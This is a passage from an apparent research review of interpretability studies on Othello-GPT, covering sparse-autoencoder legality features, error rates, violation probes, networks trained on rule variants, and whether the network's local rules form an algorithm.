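A more selective version of the experiment could locate the missing information. The layer-7 heads would receive the layer-0 stream for the current move and the normal layer-6 streams for all earlier moves, which hold boards from before the latest flips. If performance collapsed, the heads must normally pass on what layers 1 to 6 computed at the current move. Removing either the board directions or the move-logit directions from the heads' output would then show whether the last feed-forward block uses a board to compute the legal moves or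 receives a mostly complete answer.

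## Legality features found by sparse autoencoders

The census of pattern neurons and the decision trees both analyze neurons one at a time, so they can miss lines that several neurons detect jointly, and they work poorly on neurons that mix unrelated signals. Researchers expect both joint detection and mixed signals when a network represents more facts than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition.

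A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It takes a vector of activations $x$ and rewrites it as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, called features:

$$h = \max(0,\ W_e x + b), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i h_i d_i.$$

Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of $x$, and the second penalizes activity, so most of the $h_i$ are zero at any one time. A feature can draw on many neurons, each of which can contribute to many features. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder is trained without labels, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

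It matters how specific a legality feature is. The square B3 has 15 line patterns in five directions. A feature for "B3 is legal" would cover all 15, while a feature for only one of them would resemble a pattern neuron.

### Features in a smaller network

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained their own Othello model with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, leaving out dropout to reduce redundancy. The model reached 99.5% accuracy. They then trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward block.

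The features follow the order of computation that the neuron studies describe. Those in layer 0 mostly indicate the latest move, and some also indicate a flip. One is active when a player takes A4 and flips B4, which resembles L1N421's rule for the same column. Two others indicate a move on C1, one with a flip on C2 and the other with a flip on D2, so this dictionary has separate features for flips in different directions. Features in the middle layers indicate occupied squares. In the last layer, the attention dictionary has features such as "C3 is empty", and the feed-forward dictionary has features such as "B3 is legal". The legality features directly raise the logit of the matching move.

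He et al. labelled each feature by examining the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, in which it was most active. They plotted which squares were legal in those positions, what discs the board held and which discs had flipped. This method shows what a feature responds to most strongly, but not how often it is inactive when the square is legal. If a feature detected only one diagonal through B3, B3 would still be legal in all its top positions. The plot of the discs should reveal such a diagonal, but only a recall score for each of the five directions would show that a feature covers them all.

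### A flip as an AND of three discs

The clearest worked example from He and colleagues is a flip. White plays D2 on move 6, Black plays C3 on move 7, and White plays B4 on move 8. The three discs lie on a diagonal, so C3 turns white. A feature in the layer 1 feed-forward block then marks C3 and D4 as white. The researchers call these squares "mine" because they label discs from the perspective of the player who just moved. From the perspective of Black, who moves next, the squares are "theirs".

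Three layer 0 attention features contribute most to this result, and each carries information about one of the three moves. He and colleagues infer that particular attention heads supply the colours, and that the feed-forward block acts as an AND gate that registers the flip when the pattern white, black, white is complete. If so, this check is more complete than L1N421's, which ignores colours.

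To find the contributors, they divided up each neuron's output. GELU multiplies a neuron's input $z$ by a gate $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1. The input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so if the gate stays fixed at its actual value, the output is a sum too:

$$z\,\Phi(z) = \sum_k z_k\,\Phi(z).$$

Each term is one feature's share, and the bias has its own share. A feature's approximate direct contribution, as the paper calls it, is the sum of its shares over all the neurons, with each share weighted by that neuron's effect on the later feature.

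He and colleagues checked this method against removing earlier features one at a time. For each of 180 feed-forward features, they took the five largest contributors according to each method. The overlap between the two sets (intersection size divided by union size) averaged 0.68, or roughly four of the five in common.

These shares do not establish that the gate is an AND. In the three-condition neuron described earlier, which has a bias of −2.5, the gate value is 0.69 when all three conditions hold, and each condition gets a share of 0.69. With a bias of −1.5, any two conditions would be enough to activate the neuron, but all three would still get equal shares on the same board, now 0.93 each. Distinguishing these two cases requires boards on which one of the discs is missing or has the wrong colour.

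He and colleagues analysed particular inputs, chose cases with a clean structure, and do not claim to explain the network in general. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on several variants of the game, cites A. Wong's later post *Some OthelloGPT Circuits* (2025) as another use of sparse autoencoders to decompose a network into circuits.

### Why legality is hard to trace

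The same attribution method has trouble with OR, the operation that combines the lines through a square. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 1 if a certain line makes B3 legal and 0 otherwise. A network can compute "at least one line" as

$$c = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b).$$

If either line is present, the neuron inside the maximum is off and its gate is closed. The method then gives neither line any credit and attributes the whole result to the constant 1. He et al. suspect this is why their method traced one layer 4 feature mainly to bias terms.

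As with the neuron ablations, removing one line's signal is informative only on boards where no second line also makes the move legal. The three cases that He and colleagues trace in detail concern the board record, attention patterns and a flip, so they do not show what activates the "B3 is legal" feature.

### Nine of 180 board features

He et al. report that their dictionaries contained every type of feature that earlier probing studies had found, though not necessarily a feature for every square. In *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, Huben (2024) counted the features for individual squares. The 180 targets were the probe directions for mine, theirs and empty on each of the 60 squares outside the centre.

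Huben scored features by AUROC, the chance that a feature is more active in a random position where a given fact holds than in one where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. All 180 probe directions scored above 0.9, but only nine of the autoencoder's 1,024 features did, and all nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. The best feature for a disc's owner scored 0.86 and was for a corner square, where discs never flip.

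Huben's network was a weak copy of Othello-GPT, trained on 640,000 games, and about 5% of its predictions were illegal. The network's weakness probably doesn't explain the whole result, because another team reported in the comments that autoencoders on layer 6 of the original network gave very similar results. The choice of layer and the autoencoder's design mattered more. The count rose to 33 of 180 when Huben later trained autoencoders on earlier layers and let the encoder and decoder have different weights.

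Huben also looked for legality features and found several candidates, but some of them were detectors for empty squares. Suppose a square is empty in 20% of positions and legal in half of those. A perfect detector for "empty" is active in every position where the square is legal and in only one ninth of the others, so its AUROC for "legal" is 0.94, even though it uses no information about lines. Scoring the features only on positions where the square is empty would remove this advantage.

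### What the sparsity penalty rewards

An autoencoder with few single-square features may still have found meaningful features that cover several squares. One of Huben's features was strongly active when five particular squares in a row all held white discs, and more weakly active when five squares in the neighbouring line did. The layer 2 attention feature that He and colleagues traced represents six squares at once, with C2, D3 and E4 as "mine" and C3, D2 and D4 as "theirs" from the perspective of the player about to move.

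The training objective favours such combinations. Suppose a network stores three square states along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Three separate features would add 3 to the penalty, while a single feature pointing along their sum could reproduce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. For six squares, the penalties are 6 and 2.45. The size of the dictionary limits the saving. Six squares with three states each have 729 arrangements, so an autoencoder with 1,024 features can include only the most useful ones. A commenter on Huben's post suggested that runs of one colour may be among them because they are common.

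This complicates the search for line detectors. A feature for "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine" could appear in a dictionary because it describes three stored facts compactly, even if the network never combines them. The encoder's own cutoff at zero would then compute the AND. The nonlinear probes of 2022 raised the same problem.

In the 6 by 6 network, Zhang switched off nine layer 4 transcoder features whose rules concerned an opposing disc on B2. The probability of B0, a move that would be legal only without that disc, rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The combined probability of two moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. Switching off an unrelated feature had almost no effect. The network therefore uses these features, but it took nine of them to change the state of one square, and the change was incomplete.

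Zhang also found a feature that made a prediction worse. In an early position, the network gave the illegal move B1 a probability of 19.6%. Switching off one layer 1 feature lowered this to 6.2% and raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. The feature's rule combined the move history, the board and recent flips. This result is consistent with a local rule that sometimes fails, though one game cannot show how often that happens.

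### Autoencoders compared with probes

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) concluded that autoencoders separate what the network has learned more clearly than linear probes do. They trained ten autoencoders from different random starts and mapped which squares their best features described. These were mostly corners and edges in the first layer, with the centre becoming more prominent in later layers. The corresponding maps for probes looked more diffuse.

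The autoencoder maps, however, count features whose AUROC for a square's state is above 0.7, a looser standard than Huben's. The probe maps count neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to a probe. Because the maps count different things, a difference in how they look is weak evidence that one method describes the network better.

Du and colleagues also searched for stable discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. Several features in the second to fourth layers seemed to track stability. One scored 0.95 for the corner A7, then 0.91, 0.89 and 0.88 for the next three squares along the edge. But a corner disc is stable as soon as someone places it, and an edge disc is stable only if it connects to another stable disc, so a feature that detected only whether A7 was occupied could produce similar scores. Du and colleagues acknowledge that simpler edge and corner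 features may explain the result, which also varied between random starts. They did not test features for legality.

### Where the directions merge

Of these studies, only the one by He and colleagues reports clear legality features, and it describes them by square, with no direction. This conflicts less with the pattern neurons than it seems to, because where in the model researchers train a dictionary affects which features it can separate.

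Suppose 15 neurons each detect one line pattern for B3 and all write the same vector, which raises B3's logit. The feed-forward block's output shows how strongly the neurons support B3, but not which of them were active. A dictionary trained on that output can find only one feature, "B3 is legal". The separate lines are visible in the hidden layer, before the neurons' outputs are added together. He et al. trained on the outputs partly because a dictionary for the hidden layer would need about 4 to 16 times as many parameters. They also found their legality features in the network's last block, where merged signals would be expected whichever explanation is correct.

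A transcoder is better suited to separating the lines because it reads the block's input as well as reproducing its output. Each of its features applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of that input. As the four boards for C0 showed, no such sum of square states can accurately detect lines in two directions. If the input contained only the board record, the transcoder would therefore need separate features for separate directions. A single transcoder feature that accurately covered all five directions for B3 would suggest that earlier layers had already done some of the checking.

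Zhang's transcoder results leave open which kind of feature the network has. The share of features that a decision tree matched with an F1 above 0.99 fell steadily, from 58.1% in layer 0 to under 2% in the last layer. Zhang attributes the decline to checks in several directions that are hard to describe simply. But the tree inputs Zhang describes include the number and distribution of legal moves, not whether a given square is legal. A tree that tests one square at a time needs many branches to express "B3 is legal", so it could fail to match a feature with that simple meaning.

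The neuron studies therefore remain the better evidence for separate line detectors. To test the dictionaries directly, researchers could collect boards on which exactly one line makes B3 legal and group them by that line's direction. A merged feature would be active in every group, and a line feature in only one. Switching each feature off on the same boards would show whether the network relies on it.

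## Illegal predictions and altered rules as tests

The network's mistakes could help show whether it uses an exact algorithm or a collection of local rules. An exact algorithm is right in every position, however rare. Local rules are shaped by the positions seen in training, so they should fail on rare lines that no detector covers or where several fallible rules misfire together.

Illegal predictions alone are weak evidence that a network uses many local rules rather than one shared procedure. Softmax gives every move some probability, so even a network that ran the recursive test $F_d(s)$ would put a little on illegal moves, and one wrong disc in the board record could make a perfect legality test give the wrong answer. Failures on long lines are ambiguous too, because a shared procedure that extends a line by one disc per layer could run out of layers. Failures tied to particular squares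 would be stronger evidence. After allowing for how common each line is and how accurately the network has recorded its discs, a shared procedure should handle a three-disc diagonal about equally well anywhere on the board, whereas separate detectors could handle it well at C0 and badly at another edge square.

Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 investigating the network's illegal predictions, which might be rare cases that its heuristics handle badly. Nobody appears to have matched the errors to neurons since. To do so, a researcher would take each illegal top choice, confirm that the board record was correct, and list which pattern neurons for that square were active. An error rate of 0.06% gives nearly 600 errors in a million positions, which would be enough to study.

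### Errors per prediction and errors per game

Published error rates for Othello-GPT range from 0.01% to more than 10%, mainly because they count different things.

| What counts as an error | Whose moves | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice is illegal (Li and colleagues) | Random test games | 0.01% of predictions |
| Top choice is illegal (*How High Is 0.6?*) | Random test games | 0.06% of predictions |
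| Top choice is illegal just after a pass (*How High Is 0.6?*) | Random test games | 1.33% of predictions |
| Accumulated probability of an illegal move by move 58 (*From States to Dynamics*) | Network's own games | 7.1% |
| At least one illegal move in a game (*From States to Dynamics*) | Network's own games | 11.5% of games |

For the last two rows, the network played 1,000 games against itself. At each turn, the researchers drew a move at random according to the network's probabilities. This sampling occasionally selects an illegal move even when a legal one has the highest probability.

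The small probabilities of illegal moves add up over a game. In the games Nanda examined, illegal moves had log probabilities near −11, or about 0.0017% each. With 53 illegal moves, that makes 0.09% per turn, and over 58 turns the chance of at least one illegal move is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{58} \approx 5\%.$$

A network whose top choice was always legal could therefore still make an illegal move in one of every 20 sampled games. The observed rate of 11.5% of games corresponds to an average chance of about 0.2% per turn of making an illegal move.

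The 7.1% needs care, because the caption of the plot in *From States to Dynamics* describes it as the probability of an illegal next move. The paper's appendix defines it as cumulative, with $p(t')$ as the total probability on illegal moves at turn $t'$:

$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} \big(1 - p(t')\big).$$

The game counts support the appendix. Of the 1,000 games, 891 were still legal near the end of the curve and 885 stayed legal throughout, so only six more failed in the last few moves. A 7.1% risk on each late move would have produced many more failures. The curve's rise over the game also doesn't show that late predictions are worse, because cumulative risk grows even when the risk per move is constant.

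The cumulative figure is lower than 11.5% partly because it averages only over games that are still legal. It also leaves out turns on which the player due to move has to pass, where the network is much less reliable. After a pass, which the move list does not mark, the same player moves twice in a row. Most attention heads separate the two players' moves by whether they are an odd or even number of steps back, and a pass swaps odd and even for every move before it. This may explain why top-choice errors are about 23 times as common after a pass. The higher error rate does not favour local rules, because a general procedure that relied on strict alternation would have the same weakness.

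None of these measures detects the most direct effect that a gap in the line detectors would have. If no neuron detects a certain line, the network should give too little probability to the move that line makes legal. But its top choice will usually still be another legal move, and sampling will also produce legal moves. The missed line causes a visible error only if few other moves are legal.

Maar's F1 score for the intact network does count legal moves that rank too low. The score corresponds to roughly one mistake in every 18 positions with eight legal moves, while the network's top choice is illegal in one position in 1,700. These misses would therefore be a larger and more relevant sample for testing the detectors than illegal top choices.

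### Detecting that a move broke the rules

*From States to Dynamics* also tests whether the residual stream after an illegal move differs from that after a legal one. It divides illegal moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, on an empty square where neither player would flank any discs, or on an empty square where only the opponent could legally move.

The researchers took positions from 800 games and replaced the next move with an illegal move of each of three kinds, leaving all earlier moves unchanged. They trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 at that move. A probe that classified moves as legal or illegal was right 89.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing, with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, choosing between "legal" and the three kinds of violation, was right 77.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

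The directions for the three violations all have negative cosine similarity with one another. Some negative values would appear whatever the network had learned, because the researchers subtracted the average of the four class directions from each one. The resulting vectors sum to zero, and four equally long vectors that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3. The researchers consider the negative values natural because a move cannot belong to two of the classes at once, but the accuracy on held-out games is better evidence that the classes are distinct.

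These probes read the residual stream after the network has received the illegal move as input. They show whether the last move broke a rule, whereas the pattern neurons help predict which moves are legal next. The network never needs to detect whether a past move was illegal during training, because all the moves in its training games are legal.

A probe could succeed here without using a legality detector. Every legal move flips at least one disc, and the residual stream has a direction for "this square flipped on this move". A weighted sum of those directions would separate moves that flip something from moves that flip nothing. The probe might therefore be picking up the results of the flipping rules, including rules as rough as L1N421's.

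Even a probe that decodes the next legal moves would reveal little about how the network finds them. The final logits are a linear function of the residual stream, apart from a rescaling, so any network that scores legal moves far above illegal ones must make legality linearly readable at its last layer. This is true whether the network uses one general test, a thousand separate detectors or a lookup table. A probe can show where in the network the answer becomes available, but identifying the method requires studying the weights and intervening on the network.

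The probe scored lowest on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64, although this violation is the easiest to define because the same token appears twice in the move list. No training game contains a repeated move, so training never required the network to develop a signal for one. The board record may not help much either, since the square is occupied after the move whether or not the move was legal.

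The paper also describes a detector that needs no labelled violations. If $z_t$ is the stream after layer 5 at move $t$, the step length is

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert.$$

The researchers compare each step with the average for that move number in legal games and give shorter-than-usual steps higher scores. They then subtract the average score of the four moves before $t$ from the average score of the four moves starting at $t$. If the result is high, they treat move $t$ as suspect.

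This detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 for all violations, 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for occupied squares. A move that flips nothing might produce a short step because less of the board record has to change, but the paper establishes only a correlation. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw stream raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight designs. The researchers chose that design on the same 500 games they used to report its score, so some of the improvement may be luck.

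At its chosen threshold, the raw-stream detector caught 65.8% of violations and wrongly flagged 31.7% of legal moves. If those rates held in the network's own games, where about 0.2% of moves are illegal, only about one in 230 flagged moves would be illegal. The study scored only illegal moves that it had inserted, so it did not test this. Real errors may be harder to detect, since the network gave the illegal move a high enough probability to play it, and whatever caused the wrong prediction might also cause the detector to miss it.

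### Same board, different histories

Different move orders can lead to the same board with the same player to move. The legal moves are then identical, so an exact algorithm would predict the same moves after each order. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics*, the network trained on random games made the same predictions when the boards were the same, but the one trained on championship games did not. It predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal moves, most of the games it generated became invalid.

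The championship result is what we would expect if the network used rules that fit typical play and fail elsewhere. However, that network trained on far fewer games than the random-game network, and strong players reach only a narrow range of positions. Its failures show what limited data can produce, so we cannot assume that the random-game network, which the neuron studies examined, fails in the same way.

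The random-game network's success is mainly evidence about the first step, working out the board from the moves. Once two move histories lead to the same internal record of the board, the network will give the same answer for both, whether it uses separate line detectors or a single general test. The result therefore supports an accurate board record but doesn't favour either account of how the network uses it.

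In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) cite work by Vafa and colleagues (2024, 2025) as evidence that Othello networks are also especially fragile when different boards have the same legal moves, and that they tend to group boards by what can come next. Rofin and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how training works.

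The colour of some discs has no effect on the current legal moves. On the example diagonal, if D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, the line for C0 is already closed, so the colour of F3 doesn't affect that line. Rofin and colleagues call a disc useless for the next prediction if changing its colour leaves the whole set of legal moves unchanged, and useful otherwise. In a six-layer network trained on 5.12 million random games, linear probes were more accurate on useful discs than on useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

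To find out why the network records useless discs, Rofin and colleagues split the training signal into three parts. The direct part improves the next prediction through the record at the current move. The "pre-cached" part improves later predictions, which can read that record through attention. The shared part comes from everywhere else and affects the record because the network uses the same weights at every move. They trained the network once to get the final probe directions, then repeated the same run and measured how far each part moved the record towards its final form.

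| Part of the training signal | Useful discs (95% interval) | Useless discs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

As expected, the direct signal helps only the useful discs. The other two parts still support useless discs, because a disc that is irrelevant now may close a line several moves later, and the weights that record a disc when it matters also record it when it doesn't. This would explain why the network can lose part of the distinction between two boards that allow the same moves without losing all of it.

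The explanation is partial because Rofin and colleagues did not test whether the model's weaker record of useless discs causes wrong predictions. They measured the training signal for only 16 central squares in a single training run. Useless discs may also be harder to track for other reasons, such as how often they flip. If the weaker record does cause errors, illegal predictions should be more common when a line depends on a disc that had been irrelevant for many moves. That pattern would suggest that the errors come from the board record rather than from missing line detectors, so anyone matching errors to neurons would have to separate the two causes.

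### Two sets of rules in one network

Changing the rules is another way to see which parts of the computation are general. Chawla and colleagues trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on ordinary Othello and on variants of it, either alone or mixed in equal parts. In the mixed case, the input has no label for which game is being played.

One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and test for legal moves as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. It therefore differs from Othello only after a player flanks a line of three or more discs. In the other variant, DelFlank, players can move next to any disc of their own colour, and flanked discs disappear from the board.

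To compare networks across games, Chawla and colleagues used the score

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D(P\,\|\,Q)}{D(P\,\|\,U)},$$

where $P$ is the correct set of probabilities, $Q$ is the network's, and $U$ gives every move the same probability. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for uniform guessing. Networks trained on one game scored 0.995 on ordinary Othello, 0.988 on NoMidFlip and 0.997 on DelFlank.

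NoMidFlip has the same legality test as ordinary Othello, so its lower score probably comes from errors in tracking the unusual flips. This evidence is weak, because the altered flips also leave different lines on the board for the detectors to check, and Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once.

The network trained on both Othello and NoMidFlip uses largely the same board encoding for the two games. The two games' probe directions for a given square state had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. Editing the encoded board with one game's probe changed predictions in the other game nearly as well as using that game's own probe. The directions differed most for squares on which the two games often disagree.

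A small circuit in the middle layers then selects the game. Counting layers from 0, it runs from the feed-forward block of layer 3 through one attention head in layer 4 to that layer's feed-forward block. Chawla and colleagues tested the circuit on openings possible in both games, measuring how the model divided probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The Othello moves initially received 48% of this probability. Pushing the circuit towards Othello raised their share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same intervention on the next most influential head in layer 4 had no effect.

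Because both games use the same legality test, one set of line detectors could serve both, with the circuit determining which board they use. But adding a "NoMidFlip" direction to the stream in layer 4 made the predicted moves fit NoMidFlip better while barely changing how accurately later layers recorded the NoMidFlip board. The network may hold both boards and change how much weight it gives each, as Chawla and colleagues propose, or the detectors may take the game signal as a separate input.

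DelFlank would need different detectors, because a move there is legal when a "mine" disc is next to the empty square, and no line pattern has a "mine" disc in that position. A single neuron could test this for C0 by checking that C0 is empty and counting how many of its five neighbours are "mine". The network trained on both games must therefore keep its line detectors from determining its predictions in DelFlank. It seems to select which game's rules to apply by layer 4, since steering worked in layers 1 and 2 but had almost no effect in layer 4. Most line detectors in the original Othello-GPT are in later layers, so a similar network would have selected the rules before those detectors act.

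A third pairing kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token stands for which square. The directions for the same square state in the two versions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, although a single rotation of the whole space raised the similarity to 0.98. A neuron with input weights along one version's directions would hardly respond to the same line in the other. The legality test is identical in both versions, so a programmer would translate the tokens once and reuse it, but the network would need a second set of detectors, or neurons with weights for both versions.

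Chawla and colleagues did not look for legality detectors in any of these networks, so we can only infer from the board encoding whether the detectors are shared, duplicated or switched off. Repeating the census of pattern neurons on the mixed networks would answer this question. For Othello and NoMidFlip, the same neurons should respond to the same lines in both games. With scrambled tokens, we could check whether the network learned each line twice.

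## Whether many local rules amount to an algorithm

Calling Othello-GPT a "bag of heuristics" implies that its rules are separate and that they are rules of thumb, which can be wrong. The evidence that the rules can be wrong comes mainly from the first step, where L1N421 updates the board record without checking the colours of the discs.

A line pattern has no such exceptions. If C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, a move on C0 is legal on every possible board. A neuron that detects the pattern can still make mistakes, because its threshold is imprecise or the model's record of the board is wrong. The pattern neurons in the 2024 census rarely do, since their F1 scores are above 0.99, which requires a precision above 98%. Lin and colleagues selected those neurons for their accuracy, so the sample is not typical, and the legality step may also use rules of thumb, such as a bias against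 corner moves early in the game. Still, "heuristic" is a misleading name for a detector that is almost always right about the line it checks.

Lin and colleagues' most specific conjecture was that the network works out who owns each disc by combining many heuristic rules, rather than by using an algorithm with a short description. Their best guess was that the network as a whole is a bag of independent heuristics, though they said they could not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

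### The same rule, short and long

For legality, the list of local rules and the compact formula are logically the same. Let $A_{d,k}(s)$ mean that, starting next to square $s$ in direction $d$, there are $k$ "theirs" discs and then a "mine" disc. Then

$$\text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d,k} A_{d,k}(s) \;=\; \bigvee_{d,k} \big[\text{empty}(s) \wedge A_{d,k}(s)\big].$$

The left side is the short rule, and the right side is the list of line patterns for $s$. The recursive test $F_d(s)$ gives the same list when written out in full:

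$$F_d(s) = [\text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \text{mine}(s+2d)] \vee [\text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \text{theirs}(s+2d) \wedge \text{mine}(s+3d)] \vee \dots$$

Because the board is finite, there are only 960 possible patterns. A network with a perfect detector for each one would make the same predictions as a network that ran the recursion perfectly. This would be true on every board, including boards that no game can reach, so the two networks could not be distinguished by their predictions. The dispute is about how much the parts of the computation share and how short a description of them can be.

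Sharing saves little. The table compares three designs, assuming a clean board record and ignoring duplicates and the correction for moves with several lines. "Inputs" counts every square state or earlier signal that a neuron needs.

| Design | Neurons | Inputs | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector per line pattern | 960 | 4,364 | 1 |
| One detector per square and direction | 304 | 1,568 | 1 |
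| Recursion with shared signals | 396 | 1,296 | up to 7 |

The second design uses the neuron described earlier, which covers every line in one direction by giving each square half the weight of the one before. A recursive design needs slightly fewer inputs but more neurons: 336 for the line signals, including signals for the four centre squares, and 60 to check that each playable square is empty. It also has to extend a line one disc at a time, and Othello-GPT has only two or three feed-forward blocks left after its board record settles around layer 5. A scheme that joined short runs into longer ones would need fewer steps than the recursion but more intermediate signals.

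An efficient eight-layer network would therefore gain little from computing a shared signal at D1 and reusing it for C0. The lack of such signals would be good evidence against the recursion but only weak evidence against compact algorithms in general. The second design also applies the same test to every square and direction, changing only the positions. The question is then whether Othello-GPT's detectors follow a common template like this one or vary from square to square in ways no short description captures.

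### The case for a loose collection

The observations that favour a loose collection of rules are not equally strong evidence. Pattern neurons work only at particular squares, but this is true of all three designs in the table, so it does not help distinguish them. The swings in the probe readings fit fallible rules that correct one another, but the probe itself may cause some of the swings.

L1N421's missing colour check is better evidence. L1N421 responds only to moves on A4, so it would help to know whether the neurons for A5 omit the same check. If every square on the top row had a neuron that ignored colours in the same way, the omission would be systematic, and one description would cover the whole row. The collection would be much harder to compress if the omissions differed from square to square.

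In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) draws a broader conclusion from the 2024 post. She asks whether a network has a world model, meaning an internal model that is causal, abstract, relevant to the task and easy to use for answering questions. Li's nonlinear probes had not convinced her, but Nanda's linear probes impressed her, and she and several collaborators tried and failed to disprove his result. She therefore accepts that the board record affects the predictions and is relevant to the task.

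Mitchell doubts that what the network learned is abstract or efficient. If the bag-of-heuristics conjecture is right, she argues, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by stacking circles on circles, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The network would be mostly accurate, but its rules would be specific to this version of Othello and hard to adapt to a 10 by 10 board.

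Mitchell makes this conclusion conditional, and notes that as far as she knew, the 2024 post had not been peer-reviewed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a later paper, supports the existence of line detectors with a different method, but two of its five authors also worked on the 2024 project, so it is not fully independent. It also provides little evidence on the part of the post Mitchell relies on most, whether rules like L1N421's are typical of how the network updates the board.

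The 10 by 10 board is a poor test of abstraction in this network. Othello-GPT has 60 move tokens and the larger board would need 96, so many of the moves cannot be entered at all. A perfect legality checker built as a fixed circuit for 64 squares would fail in the same way. A fairer test would add the missing tokens and compare how much training this network and a new one then need. *AlphaViT* (2024), a study of game-playing transformers that take the board itself as input, found that weights trained on small boards carried over to larger ones after fine-tuning. This shows that some transformers can reuse what they learn about a game, but their input format handles different board sizes, unlike Othello-GPT's.

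Othello-GPT is efficient in the sense that it gives the legal moves in a single pass and a linear probe can read nearly every square from its residual stream. Mitchell's criticism is stronger if "efficient" means that a person could follow the calculation or extend it by hand.

Researchers found that Othello-GPT keeps an accurate record of the board and uses it, although the rules that build and read that record are fragmented. Some popular accounts go further than this evidence. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, researchers who look for a coherent representation of an Othello board inside a language model find only disconnected fragments. The article also describes a model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets. That is evidence about the danger of patchwork knowledge, but from a different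 network and task.

### Three replies from the comments

Readers of the 2024 post questioned whether a transformer could have done anything more algorithmic. One commenter argued that the network has to check every square separately whatever method it uses. It would still need to apply a rule about relative positions, such as "a disc of theirs, then one of mine", everywhere the pattern might appear. Such rules might not take less computation than a full list of conditions for each square.

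The counts in the table support this for legality. Sharing signals between squares would add neurons and layers but remove few inputs. The argument explains why the network repeats its detectors, but not why the repeated detectors would differ in which lines they combine or which conditions they omit.

The same commenter noted that a transformer cannot feed a finished board back into its earlier layers, so it also cannot run a loop the way a programmer would. A separate component for calculating flips would need its own past answers as input, so the network must use partly computed information, such as estimates that are probably right. The commenter considered other arrangements, such as computing the top half of the board before the bottom half, but this would leave much of the network unused whenever play stayed in one half.

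This is a good explanation for fallible rules in the first step. It does not rule out every exact parallel method, and the commenter presents it as a difficulty, not a proof. Attention heads also copy colours, which shows that a fairly general procedure can run on unfinished records. The argument does not apply to the second step, because legality depends only on the current board. The lack of feedback could explain errors in the board record that the line detectors read, but not any gaps or irregularities in the detectors themselves.

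Researchers could separate tracking the board from computing legal moves by training a transformer to predict legal moves from a picture of the board, then repeating the census of pattern neurons. If this network also had irregular detectors, that would show that the difficulty of tracking the board isn't what produces them. When another commenter asked what a transformer would learn from a picture of the board, someone guessed that it would find an exact algorithm, since the hard part for Othello-GPT is compressing up to 60 sequential updates into eight layers.

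A third reply concerns what "algorithm" means for a parallel machine. If a program checks legal moves with nested loops, the processor carries out a long series of local checks. If those checks all run at once, the loops disappear. Circuit theory has a similar problem. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a general method needs a family of circuits, one for each size. Theorists call the family uniform if a single program can generate all its circuits. On this view, a list of local rules could be one algorithm if a short program could generate the list.

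Uniformity is a useful idea, but it applies to families of circuits, and Othello-GPT is a single circuit. For any finite list, some program can generate it, if only by printing it, so the important factors are the program's length and how well its output matches the detectors in the network.

### Measuring how regular the rules are

Minimum description length gives a way to measure this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses it to separate memorization from understanding. The total cost of describing data $D$ with a hypothesis $H$ is

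$$L(D,H) = L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of what it leaves unexplained. A lookup table grows with the amount of data, whereas a real regularity does not. The paper also distinguishes modest compression, which encodes some local regularities, from the deeper kind in which a few reusable principles account for many cases.

The 960 line patterns are not a lookup table of games, because the list would stay the same length if the training set grew from 20 million games to 20 billion. $D$ can be the list of detectors, and $H$ a program that loops over squares, directions and lengths. Whether the network's version of the list achieves the deeper kind of compression depends on its irregularities.

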